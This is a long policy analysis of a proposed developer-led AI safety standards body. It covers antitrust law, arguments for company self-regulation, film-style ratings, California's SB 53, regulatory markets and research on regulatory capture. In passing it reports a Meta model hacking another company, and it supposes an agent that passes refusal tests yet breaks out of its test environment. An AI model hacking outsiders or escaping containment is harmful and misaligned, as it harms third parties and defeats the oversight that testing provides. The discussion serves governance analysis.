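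They see four advantages in standards, and each comes with a trade-off that they acknowledge:

- Several standards can compete, so companies can learn which practices work. But nobody has to adopt a standard, and competition can become a race to the bottom.
- People close to the technology can contribute what they know. But industry can capture the process, and others may find it hard to take part.
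- Standards bodies can respond quickly. But they may fix a practice too early, and haste can cost them legitimacy.
- A standard can spread across borders without a treaty. But governments may treat it as a tool of geopolitical competition.

Mueller and Yoo believe that careful design and government support can keep these problems manageable. They draw much of their confidence from standards for the internet, mobile networks and other digital technologies. Many of those are compatibility standards, so their success is weaker evidence for AI safety standards.

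Mueller and Yoo's argument also fits SAFA only partly. They defend consensus standards from open processes in which companies, researchers and civil society can all take part. SAFA does not yet have such a process, since three companies choose its first members and define what counts as a frontier model. But Mueller and Yoo's comparison with real alternatives helps SAFA's case. If Congress is not going to pass a law soon, SAFA should be compared with what companies would do without it, and even a weak common test might be better than that.

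### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

Even a well-designed industry body might run into competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the gains.

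Felstead identifies four concerns: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. If three developers agree on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the legal risk is fairly low because each remains free to decide what to sell and when. The risk grows if they exchange launch dates to schedule the tests. It is much higher if they agree not to release a more capable model for six months, because that directly limits what customers can buy.

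Such an agreement might violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the engineers were in effect arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down could face the same objection.

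A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the government of its work in time is liable only for actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A body that only its founders could join would struggle to meet these conditions. The law also protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part, so it could cover SAFA and still leave Google exposed.

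Several people think the antitrust risk is smaller than the debate suggests. Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work, through several existing legal routes. The Forum's information sharing and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models support this view, since the companies did both without a special exemption.

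Felstead argues that the fear can deter companies even if it is unfounded. A company's lawyers may advise against a useful meeting because a lawsuit would be expensive even if the company won. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what cooperation the law allows. Later that year the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The risk of a lawsuit is real. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI faced a suit alleging that they had illegally coordinated a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The suit does not prove that they had an agreement, but it shows how quickly public support for a slowdown can lead to court.

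Clearer guidance would be the simplest remedy. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies did something similar in 2014, when they told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyberattacks. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would go further and exempt companies that share information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption covers information, so it would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down.

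Developers have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A company could sincerely want both a law and, until one passes, permission to agree on limits. But such an agreement would also protect the companies already ahead, whatever their motives.

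*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. To use this exemption, SAFA would need a public supervisor, which its founders originally wanted but failed to get from the White House.

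## The case for leaving safeguards to each company

Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and David Sacks think each AI company should find and fix its own safety problems. They do not want a common body to decide when companies may release their models. Sacks was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Zuckerberg said in Joanna Stern's *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview* (2026), "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination". When a lab sees a problem, he added, "you just take the time that you need internally". Huang took a similar view at a conference on 15 September, saying that a company should pause if it notices its product is unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).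 Sacks thinks the fear is overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic", he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Their objections apply most directly to a body that can block a release, the kind Hassabis eventually wants, and less clearly to SAFA, whose founders had not decided what powers it would have.

### Companies already have reasons to be careful

Zuckerberg argues that customers will make companies build safe models. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote on X in September. He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking its rivals to wait. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in also supports his argument.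 The company paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added new controls (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

This argument works only if the people a model harms are customers who can leave, or if courts make the company pay for harm to everyone else. The company must also notice the danger in time. Customers will abandon an agent that keeps booking the wrong flights, but they have less reason to abandon one that does what they ask and harms a stranger. A criminal planning a cyberattack wants an agent that is aligned with him. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company. One of Meta's models hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his August essay on AI, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the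 biggest AI risk*. Commercial incentives may have encouraged a quick repair in OpenAI's case, but they did not prevent either incident.

Liability protects outsiders, and Sacks's argument relies on it. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a launch with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If launching early would earn it $20 billion, it can expect to profit by going ahead.

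Sacks has a point that approval could weaken liability, since a company might argue in court that it passed the test. But a law could rule out that defence, so a country does not have to choose between approval and liability. The European Union regulates AI through the AI Act, and from 9 December 2026 it also treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person need not prove the maker was careless.

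A company that sets its own safeguards also decides when a risk has become serious. In Meta's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that Meta should change its approach to biological risk if harmful examples begin to emerge. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he gives no threshold or procedure for making that decision. With a pathogen that spreads, waiting for the first harmful example could mean acting too late.

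### A month's delay could cost the United States its lead

Zuckerberg writes in the essay that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk. Companies copy each other's innovations within months, so he considers even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He expects models to wait in line for approval while China, "which will not adopt the same constraints", catches up.

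The argument depends on the American lead being very short and a review using up much of it. If American labs are four months ahead and release a new model every three months, a 30-day review delays each release by a month, but the delays do not accumulate, because the labs can train the next model during the review. The lead in released models falls to three months and stays there. It shrinks further only if the review also slows development, for example by depriving the labs of revenue or user feedback. If the lead were only a month, the review would eliminate it.

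Zuckerberg's own proposals could shorten the delay. He wants labs to give the government partly trained versions of new models so officials can start protecting critical systems before release. A standards body could begin its tests at the same stage, leaving only the final checks for the end, although later training might still add a dangerous ability. Zuckerberg also concedes that taking more time may be safer when the American lead is longer than a few months, so he objects to a fixed delay in every case. Meta's decision to hold back Muse for several months also suggests that he considers some delays worthwhile, though a delay at one company does not stop the rest of the industry.

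Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but they need not delay a launch, so they do little to answer the worry about speed.

### Three rivals could shut out newcomers and open models

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it can easily meet and its smaller competitors cannot. He also told the companies to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Safety rules could favor large companies even if the founders of a standards body were sincere, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If testing a model costs $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on testing, while a start-up with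 $50 million spends 10%.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, cannot withdraw copies already downloaded or stop users from removing the safeguards. A standard that required developers to be able to switch off a dangerous model would in effect ban open weights. The founders of SAFA mostly sell access to models kept on their own servers, so such a rule would affect them little.

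Zuckerberg sees this as a safety problem as well as an economic one. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). He argues in the essay that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders could use it to repair their systems. This works only if defenders can act as quickly as attackers, which is more plausible for software that a company can patch overnight than for diseases that may require a new vaccine.

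The barrier-to-entry objection holds only if the standard applies to newcomers and ignoring it is expensive. A voluntary label that nobody asks for cannot keep anyone out of the market, but it becomes a barrier if large customers, insurers or government buyers start to insist on it. Those same groups could make a voluntary safety standard effective. Any standard strong enough to restrain the companies that founded it could therefore also hurt their smaller rivals.

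The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He also wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Hassabis's capability thresholds would have a similar effect. Such exemptions would protect most start-ups, but a start-up would lose a capability exemption just as its model became good enough to compete with the founders' models. The body could reduce this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting people outside the founding companies set the thresholds.

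Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with San Francisco's food safety rules, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But a public authority enforces food safety, whereas three of the largest competitors in AI would found SAFA.

The opponents have commercial interests too. Meta plans to release open models again, and Nvidia sells chips to developers of all sizes, so it benefits when there are more developers. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that start-up founders and venture capitalists at a San Francisco technology week were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Their enthusiasm is consistent with the fear that rules would hurt newcomers, but they would also be glad to avoid the cost of fair rules.

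### Early standards could freeze immature methods

People still disagree about how to test AI models, and a common standard might make everyone use a poor method. Zuckerberg comes close to this argument when he says he prefers close collaboration with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline".

A standard written for chatbots might require testers to ask a model a thousand dangerous questions and count how many it answers. An agent could refuse them all and still break out of its test environment. If the standard weren't updated, companies might spend their safety budgets on the old test, and customers might take a pass as proof that the agent was safe.

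This would happen only if the standard prescribed a particular method, changed more slowly than the technology and discouraged companies from doing anything further. A body could avoid that by specifying what a developer must find out, such as whether an agent can escape its test environment, and letting the developer choose a method and justify it. Frequent updates, like those Hassabis proposes, would also help. But flexible rules make it harder to compare companies and easier for a developer to choose a test that its model will pass. If companies ran a small set of shared tests and were free to add others, their results would still be partly comparable and researchers could keep trying new methods.

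Leaving each company to its own methods also makes results harder to compare. If five developers test for the same danger in five different ways, their results may differ because of the tests rather than the models. Some standardisation would help researchers learn which methods work.

### Sacks's alternative: ratings like those for films

Sacks would accept at least one kind of common body. On the 21 August episode of his podcast, *All-In*, he proposed voluntary ratings for AI models, based on the Motion Picture Association's ratings for American films. According to Zhang Yaqi's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, Sacks said Musk supported the idea, but Musk did not respond to a request for comment. The main difference from Hassabis's plan is that a rating would inform the public without deciding whether a company could release its model.

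The MPA represents the major studios, and one of its divisions employs a board of raters, who are parents with no other ties to the film industry. They watch a film, discuss it and vote on a rating. G means the film is suitable for all ages, and R means anyone under 17 must be accompanied by a parent or adult guardian. A film-maker who dislikes the result can appeal, edit the film and resubmit it, or release it without a rating. The companies that submit films pay for the system through fees.

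No federal law requires a rating, but the major studios have agreed to submit the films they release in cinemas. Cinemas usually enforce the age limits, and many avoid films that are unrated or rated NC-17, the strictest rating. A rating can therefore affect a film's income considerably, and studios often cut scenes to get a milder rating.

The film rating system began in 1968, when the studios wanted to escape what the MPA's president, Jack Valenti, called the "odious smell of censorship" of the Hays Code (Kaufman (2026), in *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System*). At the height of the Code, which was the industry's own earlier set of rules, a film without the industry's approval could not play in most major cinemas. Hollywood replaced a private body that had power over releases with one that issues labels.

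Both systems helped the studios argue that the government did not need to censor films. Sacks credits the MPA with preventing more intrusive intervention by promoting standards. In April 1968 the Supreme Court confirmed that states could restrict what minors see, which gave the studios good reason to act before cities and states wrote their own classification laws. But court rulings also kept the government away. The Court extended free-speech protection to films in 1952, and later decisions made censorship harder still. A law requiring AI safety tests would not necessarily face the same obstacle, so ratings might do less to prevent one.

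Film ratings suit a danger that the audience can avoid. A parent who sees an R rating can choose another film, but a patient whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in which model was used. A label warning that a model is unusually good at hacking might also attract people who want to hack. AI ratings would work better if someone enforced them, as cinemas enforce film ratings. Cloud companies, for example, could offer the riskiest models only to customers whose identity they had checked. It is unclear from accounts of Sacks's plan who would rate the models or act on the ratings.

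Ratings would not necessarily solve the problem of barriers to entry either. Kaufman thinks the film ratings system places an "unfair burden" on independent film-makers and treats sex and violence inconsistently. A small AI developer could have similar complaints about a ratings board that the largest companies paid for.

### Refusing a common body is not refusing every commitment

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI, but Meta and xAI signed the White House accord. Zuckerberg says Meta works with external evaluators (Kanchwala, *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*). Even in his August phone call with Trump, he reportedly did not ask the president to abandon the planned regulator, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach (The News International, *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan*, 2026).

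In his essay, Zuckerberg commits Meta to having its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He thinks an industry-wide version would be helpful. Oversight by independent directors is a stronger check than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. A board could also approve weak criteria and apply them faithfully.

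Zuckerberg accepts coordination in at least one case, writing in the essay that the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI system shows any sign of harmful behaviour. Without a prior arrangement, they would have to agree during the emergency on what counts as harmful, who must stop and how to check that everyone has stopped.

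## The case for public authority behind the standard

Other critics accept that AI companies need common rules but do not want the companies to have final authority over them. They expect firms that control a safety standard to weaken it, or to leave once it becomes expensive, unless a legislature, regulator, court or public buyer can hold them to it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in an interview broadcast on 27 September that AI needs safeguards beyond self-regulation and called on Congress to pass a law, according to *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (Reuters, 2026). Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and later a senior executive at Meta, made a similar complaint the same week, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026).

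Clegg does not share the fears behind SAFA. In October he dismissed tech leaders' warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). He has also called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner". A person can want outside control of AI companies without believing that AI threatens human survival or that existing laws are good.

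### Why a standard might favour the firms it covers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades a regulator to correct a bad rule has not captured the regulator, and a bad rule written without industry influence is a mistake rather than capture. Private standards bodies and auditors can be captured too.

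Companies can capture a standard without acting in bad faith. Suppose a committee of company engineers is deciding when a model gives too much help to a would-be bioterrorist. Their test counts how many of 100 laboratory steps a novice can complete with the model's help, and the companies' current models score 30. A limit of 25 would take those models off the market, while a limit of 40 would change nothing. Nobody knows the right number, and the engineers have an incentive to find the arguments for 40 convincing. Even if the committee chose 25, a company could still withdraw from the voluntary standard.

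Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, think that more open committees would not make private standards bodies accountable to the public. Private engineers wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, and this worked well because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But many AI standards involve choices on which people reasonably disagree, such as what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring system. Hadfield and Clark call it a "democratic deficit" when private bodies make these choices, because the public cannot hold them to account.

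Frontier safety resembles the boiler case in that almost everyone agrees AI should not help people start a pandemic, but people disagree about how small the risk must be and how much delay is worth accepting to reduce it. An engineer can estimate the risk that remains at a limit of 25 or 40, but whether the public should bear that risk is a political question.

### What research on capture has found

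Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine.

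Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to SAFA. Several interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, become the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new costs and force their competitors to catch up. SAFA could have this effect even if nobody intended it, because lawmakers would probably start with its list of tests and might never ask what it left out.

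The interviews only partly support the fear of capture. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. The majority worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, so the study gives little support to Sacks's claim that large developers want strict rules to shut out rivals. Interviewees treated agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, but that count does not measure how often it changed a rule. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the EU's AI Act became law.

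*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on news reports and research into industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals to list 27 mechanisms of capture. They fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two of the mechanisms concern standards. In the first, a consortium sets practices without involving others who have a stake in them, and in the second, a dominant company dictates practices to the market. SAFA would fit the first description unless it gave outsiders a real part in its work.

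The researchers then checked their list of mechanisms against 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared because the articles were about capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Two people labelled each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then agreed on the final labels through discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the shared collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Some of the labels are very broad. "Playing victim", for example, covers companies that publicly complain that rules are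 unfair, which may sometimes be true.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Neither mechanism concerning standards was among the ten most common, perhaps because news agencies rarely report on standards committees. The list can help readers decide what to watch for in a body like SAFA, but it does not show that such bodies usually serve their founders.

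### Five ways to give a voluntary standard legal force

A government can put its authority behind a standard without writing it. The most direct way is to pass a law that cites the standard and makes it mandatory. In 2008 the US Congress did this with a toy safety standard from ASTM, a private standards organisation.

Citing a standard in law causes difficulty when the standard changes. If a law cites the 2027 edition of an AI test, companies may soon have to run an obsolete test. If it cites whatever edition is current, a private committee can change what the law requires. For toys, Congress compromised by letting a new edition take effect 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. Tests that change every three months would need shorter periods and a supervisor able to review each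 change in that time.

An agency can also accept a standard as one way of meeting a broader legal duty. Hadfield and Clark note that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a private standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, as "an acceptable means of compliance" with its certification rules. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. SAFA would need a more open procedure to qualify as such a body, as it would to receive the antitrust protection described earlier.

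The European Union puts public authority behind standards through a system known as the presumption of conformity. A law such as the AI Act sets general requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the details. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to this "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it has to prove that the method satisfies the law. EN 18286, the new quality management standard, gains this effect only when the Commission publishes its reference. If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead, so companies cannot escape a requirement just by delaying the standard.

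The presumption protects companies even when the standard they follow is weak. Hadfield and Clark complain that AI standards have mostly described procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company sets objectives such as fairness and documents its work towards them, but decides for itself what fairness requires. If a standard like that carried the presumption, a company could gain legal protection by meeting objectives it had defined itself. Much therefore depends on how closely the Commission examines a standard before it publishes the reference.

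A government can make a voluntary standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow cybersecurity guidelines from NIST, which are voluntary for most other companies. A contractor that lies about complying can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. Losing a contract can be the penalty that resolves the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A government can often add such a condition without new legislation, but its successor can remove it just as easily. The condition also has little effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, or one whose model the government badly wants.

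Courts can use a standard even if no law or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A widely used standard is evidence of what careful companies do. A developer that never joined SAFA might therefore have to explain to a jury why it skipped a test that its rivals had run.

Following the standard would help a developer defend itself in a negligence suit but would not guarantee that it wins. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. AI companies therefore could not be sure that a lax standard they wrote themselves would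 protect them. But negligence law is seriously limited as a way to make AI safer, because it requires a victim who can trace the harm to a particular model.

Insurance turns the risk of such lawsuits into a cost that a company pays in advance. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer does not follow a standard. Suppose following it cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 2% to 1%. The expected cost of claims falls by $5 million a year, so the insurer can cut the annual premium by up to that amount, and a developer that could run the tests for $3 million a year could save money. The insurer also has a reason to check that the standard works, because it loses money if it doesn't. However, insurers have few past AI claims from which to estimate the risk, and they cap payouts, so premiums barely reflect the worst disasters. A government could make insurance compulsory,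 as many countries do for nuclear plants, but it would still have to decide who pays for losses above the cap.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California has tied AI standards to the law more loosely. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made it the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states.

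The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the Act's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, starting with the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

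This clause does not require a developer to adopt any particular standard, and a company could probably satisfy it by explaining how it reviews new standards, even if it had adopted few of them. The clause matters because the Act also requires the company to comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer writes that it will run SAFA's biological weapons test before every release, then skips the test to meet a launch date. SB 53 makes breaking that promise illegal. If the developer also tells the public that it ran the test, it violates a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance. That ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

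The state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.002% of revenue, and probably much less than the company could earn by launching a major model a few weeks early. Bad publicity and the evidence that emerges in court might worry the company more than the penalty.

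A developer can also drop a standard legally. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The Act therefore does more to deter secret departures from a standard than open ones. It might also discourage developers from making precise promises, since a promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to violate than a promise to run a specific test.

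Outsiders get some help in checking. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

For safety incidents, SB 53 is closer to the European approach. Developers must report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer can then choose to follow that document instead. Once the developer declares this choice, failing to follow the document violates state law, even if the document is only guidance. SAFA's planned reporting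 rules could not qualify on their own because they would not be federal, but they might if a federal agency adopted them as guidance.

### Private regulators with a public licence

SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark would give that decision to government and leave much of the technical work to private organisations. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019, and call it "regulatory markets". It has four main steps:

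1. The government sets the result it wants, either as a number or as a general principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result.
3. The law requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, though they can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but the licence would stop them from competing by lowering the safety goal. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would attract investment in better testing methods, which they do not expect governments to develop.

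They give the example of preventing the use of frontier models to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose methods justified high confidence that a model would not add significantly to what terrorists could already do. One company might employ biologists to question the model, while another might train a second model to search for ways around its safeguards. As knowledge improved, the expert group could replace this general principle with more exact measures.

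SAFA, in contrast, would both write the tests and decide who was qualified to audit its founders. It might apply for a licence under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but it would first have to become independent of the companies it tested.

The scheme would also let countries cooperate without agreeing on one set of rules. The United States and China could set different goals and license different regulators, and a developer would need a regulator licensed in every country where it wanted to sell.

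A private regulator still depends on fees from the companies it judges. Suppose all its clients pay the same fee, and any client that fails a test switches to another regulator. A regulator with five clients loses one if it fails a dangerous model. If it passes the model, it keeps all five unless the government finds out and revokes its licence. Passing the model is therefore more profitable unless the government has at least a one-in-five chance of catching the regulator. With two clients, the chance must be at least one in two, and a regulator with a single client gains nothing by being strict. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the market would work poorly with only two or three developers, and frontier AI does not have many more. The government could reduce the temptation to pass dangerous models by assigning regulators to developers, but this would remove much of the competition that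 the scheme relies on.

Hadfield and Clark cite two failures as warnings about private checks that government doesn't oversee well enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the company properly, and two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

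### Capture, staff shortages and delay in government

Moving authority to government does not remove the risk of capture. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In four of them, an official had a stake in a company while in office. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg drafted and Trump signed, is a good reason not to treat a government's endorsement as proof of independence.

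Public bodies usually have duties that a private consortium lacks. A US agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and defend the final rule if someone challenges it in court. Voters can also replace the politicians who appoint its leaders. These safeguards give outsiders a better chance of discovering and reversing capture, though they do not prevent it. Wei and colleagues recommend adding more technical experts in government, independent funding for research, and stronger ethics rules on officials' later jobs. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency rules alone would be enough.

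The shortage of staff is harder to answer, because even under regulatory markets, government would need experts who could tell a good test from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark suggest that overseeing five or ten private regulators would be easier than overseeing 1,000 AI companies. That advantage largely disappears at the frontier, where there are only a few developers. Private regulators could still help by paying for specialists and tools that a public agency could not afford, and the agency could charge licence fees to fund its own experts.

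Governments are also slow. On 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). More than three weeks later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Even after a government acts, its rules may not last. President Biden directed NIST in a 2023 executive order to prepare guidelines for red-teaming AI models, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

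China has moved faster. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by the following year a government standards committee had turned them into specific tests, as Hadfield and Clark describe. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that the standard says it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. This shows that a public authority can produce detailed AI tests quickly, but China is a one-party state and its rules require models to uphold "core socialist values". Hadfield and Clark say that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the cost and quality of the models.

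A democracy could save time by having its legislature set the goal and letting a faster body update the tests, but it would still have to pass the first law. Until then, a voluntary body such as SAFA could give legislators tested methods to build on, or it could persuade them that the industry already has the problem under control.

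## Whether large firms bend what a standard says: evidence from telecoms, the internet and office documents

The three positions disagree first about a matter of fact. Supporters of developer-led standards expect a good procedure to stop a large firm from writing the text to suit itself, while critics expect the firm to get much of what it wants anyway. Researchers have studied this mainly in telecoms and internet standards bodies, which publish who attended each meeting and what they proposed. Because nobody can observe the standard that a committee would have written without its largest member, researchers look for indirect signs of influence, such as whose patents a standard requires, how long agreement takes and who chairs the meetings.

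### How 3GPP decides what goes into a mobile standard

A company joins 3GPP through one of seven regional organisations, such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), often for a small fee. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) counted 279 members in 2014, after grouping subsidiaries with their parent companies. Anyone can suggest a new feature, but at least four members must agree to work on it. Members then send contributions to the working groups. These are documents that propose solutions to technical problems or changes to a draft.

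Any member can object to a contribution, and its author then has to work with the objector and bring back a revised version. If they cannot agree, the chair calls a vote, and the contribution needs 71% in favour. With 100 members voting, 30 can block it. Even the largest company therefore needs allies to win a vote or block a contribution.

Each member has one vote in 3GPP's elections for chairs, according to Baron and colleagues. ETSI gives a company between one and 45 votes, depending on its telecoms revenue. Even where each member has one vote, a corporate group may have more if several of its companies are members. The membership lists that Baron and colleagues collected included several Vodafone companies.

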